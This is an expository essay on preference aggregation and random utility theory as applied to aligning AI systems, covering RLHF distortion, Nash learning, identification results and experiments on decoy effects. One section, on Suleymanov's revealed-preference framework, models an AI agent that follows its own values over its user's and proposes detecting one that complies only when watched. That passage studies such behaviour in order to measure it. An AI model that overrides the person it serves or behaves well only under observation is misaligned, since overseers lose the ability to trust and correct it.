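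Fitting a reward can cause more distortion than this unavoidable minimum. If the chatbot may give any answer, the distortion is at least about β for large β and at most about β²/4. In practice, developers keep the chatbot close to its pre-trained version, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In their analysis, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the votes without fitting a separate reward, has the same distortion.

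In a numerical example of their construction for the exponential case, β is 10. Nearly everybody values options a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, but 3 people in 10,000 value them at 0, 1 and 0. Almost all comparisons involve c. Option a beats c in about 0.027% of votes and b beats c in about 0.035%, because the few people who love b nearly always vote for it. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a, although a is worth more than 300 times as much on average. This does no harm if the chatbot can produce c. But if the pre-trained version almost never produces c and the chatbot has to stay close to that version, training will push the chatbot towards b instead of a.

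*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by looking for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than fitting a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest possible, even when the chatbot has to stay close to its pre-trained version. If the lottery's average value were too far below the best available, the best lottery would beat it, which the definition rules out. The guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't help in every case. For example, in the three-option example with β = 10, A beats both B and C, so Nash learning also selects A.

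How much this matters depends on how decisive people are. When β is 1, the best methods lose only about 8% even in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. In theory, its top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, though they haven't shown that this has happened in any actual ranking.

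### Duplicated answers

Reward fitting also has a version of the red-bus problem. In the three-option example with β = 10, A has a higher average share than B, but B does slightly better against C (62%) than A does (60%). If we add near-copies of C to the set of answers and compare every pair equally often, results against C count for more. Once there are eight copies of C, the fitted reward ranks B above A, even though nobody's values have changed. It is only luck that this switch favours B, the option with the higher average value.

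Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fitting method has this flaw in general, so adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can change the rewards substantially. Their solution weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then mostly takes weight from the original and leaves the other answers' weights almost unchanged. They proved that fitting with these weights is robust to near-copies.

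Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the result with descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard method gave the highest average reward to those about romance. After the researchers added near-copies, it gave the highest reward to those about art. The weighted method's rewards stayed about the same. The researchers say that they chose the case to show the problem and that it doesn't establish how common near-copies are in practice. The weights also depend on how we measure the distance between answers and on what we count as a possible answer.

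### Using what is known about each person

All these methods lose value partly because they give everybody the same answer, or the same lottery over answers. In the three-option example, the best single option is worth 7 on average. If we knew which function each person had, we could give A to the 60% and C to the 40%, and everybody would get 10.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to chatbots that have some information about their users, such as their settings or earlier conversations. The developer lists possibly overlapping groups of users in advance, and the algorithm keeps a lottery for each group. For each user, it combines the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to, then updates those lotteries after the user's single vote. With enough votes, the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for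 the whole population holds for every listed group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning that almost nothing is lost.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one vote per person and to measure the value each method delivered. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The improvement depends on group membership predicting what people like. They prove that no method can improve on the original worst-case guarantee when group membership carries no information about people's values.

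## Can the distribution over value functions be recovered from choices?

Choices alone usually don't determine the distribution over value functions when there are four or more ordinary options. A distribution is *identified* if no other distribution under consideration gives the same choice probabilities on every menu. The distribution over rankings is identified when there are three options, but with four, two distributions that have no ranking in common can give the same choice probabilities on every menu.

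### Fishburn's example

Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) illustrates it with four types of voter and four transport policies.

| Type of voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | rail | buses | congestion charge | bike lanes |
| Incrementalists | buses | rail | bike lanes | congestion charge |
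| Suburban commuters | rail | buses | bike lanes | congestion charge |
| Urban commuters | buses | rail | congestion charge | bike lanes |

Suppose one town is half activists and half incrementalists, and another is half suburban commuters and half urban commuters. A poll that reports only vote shares cannot be used to distinguish the towns, because the shares are the same in both on all 11 menus with at least two policies. On the four menus that include both rail and buses, each gets half the votes. On the six that include only one of them, that one gets every vote. On the remaining menu, the congestion charge and bike lanes each get half.

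The towns differ in which preferences go together. In the first, everyone who prefers rail to buses also prefers the charge to bike lanes. In the second, everyone who prefers rail to buses prefers bike lanes to the charge. If a council decides to build the railway and introduce the charge, half the voters in the first town get their way on both decisions and half on neither, while every voter in the second town gets their way on exactly one.

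Most populations are less extreme, but the uncertainty can still be large. Caradonna and Turansick consider a town with 25% activists, 25% incrementalists, 37.5% suburban commuters and 12.5% urban commuters. We can replace equal numbers of activists and incrementalists with equal numbers of suburban and urban commuters, or the reverse, without changing any vote share. The votes are therefore compatible with any share of suburban commuters from 25% to 62.5%.

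### What the choices still determine

Falmagne proved in 1978 that two distributions over rankings produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they have the same Block–Marschak sums (Caradonna and Turansick, *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, 2024). The sum S(x, M) is the probability that x ranks first in M but below everything outside it. Distributions with the same choice probabilities have the same sums because the sums are calculated from those probabilities. The converse holds because the sums also determine P(x, M), the probability that x is chosen from M. In each ranking that puts x first in M, x and everything ranked below it form a single menu N that contains M. Adding up S(x, N) over all menus N that contain M therefore gives P(x, M).

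Choices therefore determine how often each option is best, second best and so on. With n options, x is k-th best when exactly n − k options rank below it, so we find how often this happens by adding up S(x, M) over all menus of n − k + 1 options that include x. In both of Fishburn's towns, the congestion charge is third for half the voters and last for the other half. We can also work out each option's average position and how often any given options rank above it.

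When we observe only choices, we lose the correlation between one part of a ranking and another. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows that this loss leaves more than one possible distribution exactly when two rankings with positive probability have the same options in their top k places, for some k, but differ both in how they order those options and in how they order the rest. Activists and incrementalists are such a pair, with k = 2. Exchanging the lower parts of their rankings produces the two types of commuter.

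Caradonna and Turansick prove that repeated exchanges of this kind connect any two distributions that produce the same choices. Sometimes more than one exchange is needed. Suppose a population is split equally between the rankings abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe. The first two have the same top two options, so we can exchange their lower parts to get abefcd and bacdef. Now bacdef has the same top four options as cdbafe, and exchanging their last two places gives bacdfe and cdbaef. The new population shares no ranking with the original, but both choose each option equally often from every menu.

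Turansick's condition implies that with four or more options, a distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability is never the only one that fits the choices. Excluding enough rankings in advance, as single-crossing families do, can make the distribution unique. But Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that as the number of options grows, the share of rankings that an identified model can allow quickly approaches zero.

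Better data can solve the problem without excluding any rankings. If we record which voter made each choice, two choices from each voter, one between rail and buses and one between the charge and bike lanes, are enough to distinguish Fishburn's towns. This doesn't work if each person chooses only once, or if one person draws a new value function for every choice.

### Why lotteries restore uniqueness

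A lottery can combine two menus into one, so a single choice reveals two comparisons. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a town chooses between rail and buses or between the charge and bike lanes, and each voter must state in advance her choice in each case. If she maximises expected value, she states her true preference in both cases, because the value of one answer doesn't depend on the other. In the first town, half the voters choose rail and the charge, and half choose buses and bike lanes. In the second, half choose rail and bike lanes, and half choose buses and the charge.

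*Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) uses this argument to explain the uniqueness half of Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem. We can blend in further menus to find the joint probability of any number of comparisons. These probabilities determine the whole distribution, except for the zero point and unit of each value function.

In the three-option example, suppose a policy draws one value function at random and uses it to choose between B and a lottery that gives A with probability t and C otherwise. The lottery is better under function 1 when t is above 70%, and under function 2 when t is below 30%. The policy therefore chooses the lottery with probability 0.4 when t is below 30%, never when t is between 30% and 70%, and with probability 0.6 when t is above 70%. We can recover both credences from the sizes of these jumps, and how far B lies between the worst and best options under each function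 from the values of t where they occur. If the policy instead averages the value functions, we cannot separate credence from scale, however many lotteries we offer.

With more prizes, we need lotteries that combine them. Suppose all the candidates value the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1. In one population, half the people value both of two middle prizes at 0.2, and half value both at 0.8. In another, half value the first middle prize at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, and half do the reverse. Each middle prize has the same distribution of values in both populations. But a coin toss between the middle prizes is worth 0.2 or 0.8 to people in the first population and 0.5 to everyone in the second. If we offer people a choice between the coin toss and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best prize and a 40% chance of the worst, half the people in the first population choose the coin toss, and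 nobody in the second does.

*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof based on the same idea. Choices between lotteries that differ slightly reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the prizes' values. Those distributions determine the joint distribution of the values, by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

### When values are not linear in probabilities

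The argument relies on the independence condition, which many people violate in Allais's problem. Lin studies what happens when preferences have more flexible forms. In one of them, *weighted expected utility*, each prize x has a value u(x) and a positive weight w(x), and a lottery p is worth

V(p) = Σ u(x) w(x) p(x) / Σ w(x) p(x).

Suppose the worst, middle and best prizes have values 0, 1/2 and 1. The worst and best have a weight of 1, but one person gives the middle prize a weight of 1/2 and another gives it a weight of 2. Lin offers them two choices:

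| Lottery | Value with weight 1/2 | Value with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half middle, half best | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 worst, 3/4 best | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half worst, half middle | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3/4 worst, 1/4 best | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first person prefers the first lottery to the second and the fourth to the third. The other person has the opposite preferences. Suppose one new person uses a weight of 1/2 for lotteries worth at least 1/2 and a weight of 2 for the rest, and another does the reverse. These rules produce consistent rankings because both original people agree on which lotteries are worth at least 1/2. An equal mixture of the new people makes the same choices from every menu as an equal mixture of the original ones. But one of the new people prefers the first lottery to the second and the third to the fourth, which neither original person does. This is Fishburn's exchange applied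 to lotteries, and blending menus no longer reveals the exchange.

The new people's preferences are not weighted expected utility, so we could exclude them by assuming that everybody's are. Lin proves that this restores uniqueness with three prizes, as long as everybody prefers shifting probability to better prizes, but not with four or more. Uniqueness holds for any number of prizes under *disappointment aversion*, the economist Faruk Gul's model, in which people adjust only the value of outcomes that are better than the lottery as a whole. If the lottery is worth v, a better outcome worth u counts as (u + βv) / (1 + β), where β measures aversion to disappointment. Choices then determine the joint distribution of β and the values of the prizes. Weighted expected utility and disappointment aversion are both close to expected utility, so a model can be close to it without guaranteeing a unique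 answer.

A unique answer within one family can also be wrong. Lin constructs a population in which everybody violates independence, but in such different directions that the population's choice probabilities exactly match those of a population of expected-value maximisers. Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem would give a unique distribution over value functions for this population, even though none of its members maximises the expected value of any such function.

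### Separating values from errors

So far we have treated every choice as the best one under some value function. If people also make errors, we have to decide which part of their behaviour reflects what they value. Im's slides on Strzalecki's book state that, for a finite set of options, any random utility representation can take the form v(x) + ε(x), where v is a fixed value function and ε is a random error.

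If we place no restrictions on the errors, v can be any function. For any random value U(x) that explains the choices, we can choose any v and define the error as U(x) − v(x). The sum of v(x) and the error is still U(x), so the choices don't change. In the three-option example, we could claim that C is truly worth 100, that the others are worth nothing, and that large errors offset the difference.

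Requiring the errors to average zero doesn't help by itself. In the example, v would then be the credence-weighted average, which ranks B first. But multiplying function 2 by 10 puts C first without changing the choices among A, B and C. Logit and probit avoid this problem by making stricter assumptions about the errors, so their values are only as credible as those assumptions.

### Inferring values and rationality together

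In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann extended this problem to behaviour in general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. A fully rational planner takes the action with the highest reward, while other planners represent biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

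Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, since there is always a planner that would turn it into π. The observer might hope to rule out strange explanations by preferring simple ones, but some of the strangest are very simple:

- The person is fully rational, and R gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
- She always takes the worst action, and R gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
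- R gives 0 to everything, and her planner produces π regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. If the explanation is compatible with π, we can turn that program into one that produces π by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no compatible explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three explanations on the list needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are all almost as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the explanation we want, with ordinary values and recognisable biases, to be more complex, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases.

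One reply is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may itself calculate what she values and then apply her biases. The explanation we want would then be about as simple as the others, which weakens the claim that a preference for simplicity counts against it. But if the explanations are nearly tied, the observer still can't tell which to believe. Two of them assign her opposite values, so a helpful machine would do opposite things depending on which one it accepted.

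Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which specify what counts as evidence of a person's values. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people don't systematically choose what they consider worst. Others are contentious. Suppose someone says every morning that she will stop eating dessert and eats it every evening. We could trust her actions and conclude that she values dessert and her statements are insincere or mistaken, or we could trust her statements and treat eating dessert as a lapse. Observing more of the same behaviour won't tell us which interpretation is right.

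An observer could also study a person's mistakes on tasks where her goal is known, such as a game she has been paid to win, and assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. This seems the most practical reply, because part of the assumption can be checked on other tasks with known goals. The reply is weakest for choices about health, family or morality, where nobody can supply the correct answer in advance. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with other information.

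### Telling an AI's values from its user's

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, adopts assumptions strong enough to separate two value functions. An AI agent chooses on behalf of a person. With probability α it follows the person's values, and otherwise it follows its own:

P(x, M) = α u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − α) v(x) / Σ v(y).

Both parts are logit models, where u(x) and v(x) are the exponentials of the person's and the AI's values. Suleymanov calls α the AI's *compliance*, and the similarity of u and v its *alignment*. An AI with values very different from the person's can behave well if it is highly compliant, but even a small drop in compliance may then make its behavior much worse.

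Each part of the mixture satisfies Luce's condition of constant odds, but the mixture itself does so only if α is 0 or 1 or the two sets of values are the same. Changing odds therefore indicate a second value function.

In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, we also observe the person's own choices. In his example, the AI chooses x, y and z equally often from the full menu, while the person chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The AI looks indifferent. But from x and y alone, it chooses x with probability 7/15, whereas Luce's condition would require 1/2. We can measure this change in odds by the AI's probability of x on the full menu times its probability of y on the pair, minus the same product with x and y exchanged:

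1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.

We then combine the AI's probabilities on one menu with the person's on the other, swap the menus and repeat. The two results add up to 2/45. Suleymanov proves that dividing the first measure by this sum gives α, which is 1/2 here. Subtracting the person's share from the AI's choices leaves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AI's own ranking is the reverse of the person's.

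If the AI always chooses with the same probabilities as the person, we can't tell whether it shares the person's values or merely complies. A real observer would also have to estimate the probabilities. In the example, the change in the odds is only twice its standard error even after more than 2,000 choices from each menu.

In the field setting, we see only the AI's choices. Exchanging u with v and α with 1 − α leaves the formula unchanged, so we can never tell which values belong to the person. Apart from this ambiguity, Suleymanov proves that four options are enough to recover the distribution in all but exceptional cases. His method sets the value of one option to 1 and derives a cubic equation for the value of each of the others. An option's true values under u and v both solve its equation, but the equation may also have a third, false solution.

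He tests this on choices generated with u = (1, 2, 4, 5), v = (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and α = 3/4. The equation for the second option has the solutions 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Pairing 2 with 0.8 implies that α is 3/4 or 1/4, and pairing 2 with 1.34 implies that it is about 0.41 or 0.59. The other pair is impossible because it implies a negative probability. The equations for the remaining options are consistent only with 3/4 or 1/4. We learn that the two rankings are opposites and that one has three times the weight of the other, but not whether the AI usually obeys the person or ignores them.

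Suleymanov suggests comparing α between the two settings to detect an AI that complies only when it is being watched. The comparison would depend heavily on the logit assumption. The commuter who chose between a car and two buses violated Luce's condition without an AI. An agent that copied this commuter perfectly would also violate it. The field method could then mistake the commuter's own mixed preferences for a conflict between the commuter and the agent. The laboratory setting is safer because we can check whether the person's choices satisfy the condition.

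### Fitting one value function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked whether language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question 20 times per model, reversing the order of the outcomes half the time. By default, they compared about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs.

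They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has its own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They checked how often the fitted means correctly predicted the majority answer for pairs that they had left out of the fitting.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for randomly generated answers. GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer to a question 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random answers, which exceeds 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. The fit was better for more capable models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. More capable models also valued lotteries closer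 to the expected value of their outcomes.

These results are good evidence that the models' preferences are not random. One ranking predicts most of GPT-4o's majority answers, including answers to questions not used in the fitting. The test can also detect widespread circular preferences, because the outcome with the higher mean must win the majority.

A language model's majority answers can be consistent even if it has more than one value function. Suppose it draws function 1 with probability 0.6 and function 2 with probability 0.4 each time it answers. The majority answer then always follows function 1, whatever function 2 is, so there are no circular majorities and a single ranking predicts every majority answer. If the functions disagreed on a quarter of the pairs of options, the more frequent answer would still occur 90% of the time on average, about as often as GPT-4o's did.

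The exact percentages don't necessarily help. In the three-option example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 60%. Thurstone's model fits this almost perfectly if A has a mean of 0.253 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C have means of 0 and −0.0036 and standard deviations of 0.01. Two nearly opposite value functions can therefore look like one function with a very noisy value for A.

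A chooser whose majority choices form a cycle may still have coherent value functions. Drawing at random from three rankings can produce such a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) analysed experiments with 26 people and found four whose majority choices were not transitive but whose choice probabilities still fitted some distribution over rankings.

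The design also treats some systematic behaviour as indifference. A language model that always picks the first outcome listed would choose each outcome in half of the 20 questions, so it would look like a model with no preference.

Choices among three outcomes could reveal some information that pairwise choices don't. In the three-option example, the fitted Thurstone model predicts that B will be chosen about 24% of the time when all three options are available, while a policy that draws function 1 or function 2 never chooses B.

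## Where does a mixture of coherent value functions fail to act coherently?

The choices of a mixture of coherent value functions can form patterns that no single coherent value function would produce, such as a cycle or a series of steps that undo each other. Other patterns, including some that are common in people, cannot come from any mixture of value functions. Neither kind of pattern is automatically a fault, so for each one we need to ask what the decision-maker loses by it.

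### Majorities that form a cycle

The majority preferences of the imaginary parliament could form a cycle, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The choices of a policy that draws one value function at random can also form a cycle. Suppose three value functions each have a credence of one third, and they rank the options x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy.

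| Ranking | x or y | y or z | z or x |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | x | y | x |
| yzx | y | y | z |
| zxy | x | z | z |
| Choice with probability 2/3 | x | y | z |

The policy favours x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 2/3.

These choices violate *weak stochastic transitivity*, the condition that if P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x over z) is also at least 1/2. Here the first two probabilities are 2/3 and the third is only 1/3. A stronger version requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. The logit model satisfies the stronger version because if x is worth at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then the gap in value between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z.

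Two value functions of unequal credence can't produce such a cycle, and neither can a single-crossing family. In a single-crossing family, the functions that prefer x to y all lie at one end of the order, so any majority includes the function in the middle, and the majority choices match that function's ranking.

Satisfying the condition is only weak evidence that choices come from a single value function. The pairwise choices in the three-option example satisfy even the strong version, although they come from two nearly opposite functions.

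Violating the condition is not always a fault. If three people hold the three rankings in the table and each chooses for themselves, the record of their choices contains a cycle, but everyone gets what they want. Whether a single policy loses anything depends on how often it draws a value function.

### Drawing once and redrawing

Suppose the policy with the three rankings starts with x. A trader offers to swap x for z in return for a small fee, then z for y, and then y for x. The fee is too small to change any function's ranking of the options.

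If the policy redraws before each offer, it accepts each one with probability 2/3, so it accepts all three with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. In that case it owns x again and has paid three fees. If the trader keeps making offers round the cycle, the policy accepts two thirds of them on average.

If the policy draws once and keeps the result, it can't complete the cycle. With the ranking xyz, it refuses the first offer. With zxy, it takes z and refuses y. With yzx, it takes z, then y, and refuses x. In each case it ends up with the option it ranks highest and pays at most two fees.

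The loss comes from redrawing, not from the cycle in the majorities. The three-option example has no cycle, but a redrawing policy that owns C has a 0.6 probability of paying to swap it for A, and then a 0.4 probability of paying to swap back. With probability 0.24, it therefore pays twice and still owns C.

Redrawing can also waste effort when nobody is trying to exploit the policy. Suppose a charity spends one month hiring either nurses or teachers and the next month buying either medicines or textbooks. Nurses with medicines make a clinic, which is worth 10 under function 1 and nothing under function 2. Teachers with textbooks make a school, for which the values are reversed. Any other combination is almost worthless, though even without the staff to use them, medicines are worth slightly more than textbooks under function 1 and slightly less under function 2.

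With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a charity that redraws its value function each month opens a clinic with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a school with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The remaining 48% of the time, it ends up with nurses and textbooks or with teachers and medicines. The expected value is about 3.6 under function 1 and 1.6 under function 2. Drawing only once gives 6 and 4, which is better under both functions. The problem grows with the number of steps, and if a project needs ten steps that all serve the same function, a policy that redraws at each step completes it only about 0.6% of the time.

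Redrawing does not reduce expected value when decisions are unconnected. If the policy chooses between A and C twice, and the values add up, keeping one draw and redrawing both give an expected total of 12 under function 1 and 8 under function 2. Redrawing has an advantage for someone who dislikes extreme results, because it lowers the probability of a zero total under function 1 from 40% to 16%. A policy should therefore keep its draw while its decisions depend on each other, but it may be hard to know in advance which decisions those are.

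### How a persistent draw appears in later choices

To tell whether a policy redraws its value function, we have to look at how its later choices depend on its earlier ones, not just at the overall choice frequencies at each date. We can compare three methods for a policy that chooses between A and C twice. It can draw a value function once, redraw every time, or use an intermediate method that keeps the old value function with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws again.

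| Method | Chooses A overall | Chooses A after A | Chooses A after C | Wasted charity projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually keep | 60% | 92% | 12% | 9.6% |
| Redraw | 60% | 60% | 60% | 48% |

In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study the general case, in which a person's value function can change over time with any degree of persistence. In their example, someone who voted Republican in 2016 was more likely to do so in 2020 than someone who had voted Democrat, because the first vote revealed something about lasting political preferences. The probability of a later choice, given an earlier one, is the probability that the later value function ranks the later choice highest, given that the earlier function ranked the earlier choice highest.

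This kind of history dependence has limits. Suppose one group of shoppers chooses between brands x and y, a similar group can also choose z, and the same share of each group chooses x. Anyone who chooses x when z is available would also choose it when z is missing, so the equal shares mean that the same kinds of shopper choose x in both groups. Their next choices should therefore follow the same probabilities. Frick and colleagues make this a formal condition, which excludes the "mere exposure effect", in which simply seeing an option without choosing it affects later behaviour.

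Ignoring history can also make choices appear to violate regularity. In another of their examples, parents choose one of two elementary schools and then after-school care. All of them can keep the child at home or pay for a private centre, and school 1 also runs a cheaper programme. At school 1, 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at school 2, even though parents at school 1 have more options. But different parents choose the two schools. Those who find it costly to have a child at home may prefer school 1 because it gives them another alternative.

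School admission lotteries can separate the two explanations. Parents who apply to school 1 and lose the lottery have the same preferences on average as those who win, so the losers' choices at school 2 show what parents at school 1 would do without the cheaper programme.

Li (2022), in *Dynamic Random Choice*, studies choices from finite menus without lotteries and looks for a distribution over whole sequences of rankings. One requirement is that the first menu doesn't affect the overall shares in later choices. If a policy draws once, the probability that it later chooses A over C is 0.6 whether its first choice was between A and B or between B and C, because the first choice reveals which function the policy drew without changing the draw. Li proves that with three options in each period, this requirement and a multi-period version of the Block–Marschak test guarantee that such a distribution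 exists and is unique. With more options, these two conditions are not enough, and Li gives a stronger condition that is.

Choices can violate Li's requirement if making them changes a person's values, as when someone comes to like coffee by drinking it. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) proves that no dynamic random utility model can reproduce this kind of feedback. The theory therefore covers values that change over time, but not values that change because of past choices.

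It is unclear how often people behave as if they redraw their value function. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) analysed repeated choices and found that fixed value functions could not explain the population's behaviour, but a model in which each person draws a new function every period could. Their model allows any correlation between successive draws, so it covers both persistent and independent draws.

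Practice may make people more consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, 2024) gave 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without telling them the results. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter were consistent across all 75 choices. Some apparent redrawing of value functions may therefore be temporary confusion about an unfamiliar task.

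### When a single draw is worse under every value function

Drawing once prevents the losing cycle and the wasted projects, but it can still be a poor way to choose. In the three-option example, drawing has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 under function 1 and 0.4 × 10 = 4 under function 2. B is worth 7 under both, so it is better than drawing whichever function is right.

This objection doesn't depend on a common scale. If we multiply every value under function 2 by 10, drawing is worth 40 and B is worth 70 under that function, so B is still better. The objection does require the sizes of the differences within each function to be meaningful. If B were worth only 5 under both functions, it would be better than drawing according to function 2 but worse according to function 1, and the objection would fail.

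The policy always gets the best possible result according to the function it draws. It gets A after drawing function 1 and C after drawing function 2, and each is worth 10 under the function drawn. But the function drawn may not be the right one. If function 1 is right, the policy still follows function 2 on 40% of occasions and gets nothing of value. Averaged over both possibilities, the policy's expected value under the right function is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 7 for B.

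Averaging with positive weights never selects an option that is worse than another under every function, because the better option also has a higher weighted average. Drawing a function at random is consistent with some set of weights only if all the options it might select tie for the highest weighted average. No weights achieve this for A and C, which tie only when the weights are equal, and each then averages 5 while B averages 7.

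The objection applies when one policy chooses an option on behalf of whichever value function is right. It doesn't apply to 100 people who choose for themselves, 60 with function 1 and 40 with function 2. They also choose A and C in a ratio of 60 to 40, but each person gets an option worth 10 to them. The same choice frequencies can therefore be ideal for a population but wasteful for a single policy.

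### Compromise options

Neither candidate function ranks B first, so no mixture of the two can explain why a decision-maker chooses B from the full menu. A mixture can explain that choice if it also includes the credence-weighted average of the two functions.

The *compromise effect* is a stronger challenge to random utility. It occurs when an option becomes more attractive because other options place it in the middle. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) gives the example of airline fares, where adding a premium fare may lead more people to choose the fare that was previously the most expensive. If the middle fare's share increases only relative to the cheapest fare's, the choices violate Luce's condition, but a mixture could still explain them. No mixture can explain them if the middle fare's share of all choices increases, because that violates regularity.

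A policy that picks randomly between functions 1 and 2 shows the opposite pattern. It sometimes chooses B when the only other option is A or C, but never when A and C are both available.

### Decoys

A *decoy* is an option that is clearly worse than one alternative, called the target, but not clearly worse than another. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding a decoy to a menu could lead more people to choose the target. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and it can occur even when nobody chooses the decoy.

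Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found a large attraction effect with gambles. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. Some could also choose a decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects but has a larger prize than the first. Adding the decoy increased the share of people who chose the second gamble from 14% to 28%. In a similar experiment with smaller prizes, the corresponding share rose from 21% to 37%. Under any distribution over rankings, adding the decoy could not have increased either share.

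The attraction effect disappeared when Frederick and colleagues showed each probability as the shaded part of a wheel instead of a number. The target's share was then 24% without the decoy and 26% with it in one experiment, and 34% and 35% in the other. They also ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as fruit, hotel rooms and drinks that people could taste, and found no effect in any of them.

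In one of those studies, people chose between two brands of bottled water. Adding a third brand called Duck Fart reduced the target's share from 70% to 52%. Since only 2% chose Duck Fart, the competitor's share must have risen from 30% to about 46%. That rise also violates regularity, although the decoy helped the competitor instead of the target. The absence of an attraction effect therefore doesn't show that people's choices fit a mixture.

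Later researchers found the effect in more settings. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people on choices among products such as laptops, cars and paper towels. They specified their analysis in advance and found a robust effect across conditions, though its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. Studies in which people judge things by eye have had mixed results, and *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) notes that some found the reverse.

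These results don't all bear on regularity. Hasan and colleagues left out people who chose the decoy and measured the target's share of the remaining choices. Suppose two options each have a 50% share, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 48% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy. The target's share of the counted choices rises to 53%, which is an attraction effect by this measure. But its share of all choices falls, so regularity holds and the example violates only Luce's condition of constant odds.

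The meta-analysis *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* found that decoys violated Luce's condition throughout, but violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found an attraction effect in risky choices that was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied considerably between people.

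Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 effects of this general kind, published over more than 40 years, and concluded that the attraction and compromise effects had the strongest support. But most studies were unrealistic, mainly because participants' choices had no economic consequences for them. The evidence is good enough to reject random utility as a complete account of human choice, since that takes only a few reliable violations of regularity. It is much less clear how often decoys change what people buy.

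Averaging value functions after normalising each by its range over the menu also produces an attraction effect. In the earlier example, a policy that did this switched from x to y when z was added to the menu, because z widened the range of function 1. The same switch occurs if z is worth 0.5 instead of 0 under function 2. With that value, z is a decoy for y, because it is worse than y under both functions but better than x under function 2.

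Psychologists have suggested that people do something similar. A decoy can widen the range of the attribute on which the target is weak, which may make the weakness seem less important. In Castillo's experiment, however, people gave more weight to an attribute when its range increased. So a rule that normalises over the menu can reproduce the attraction effect without explaining why people show it.

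### Large menus

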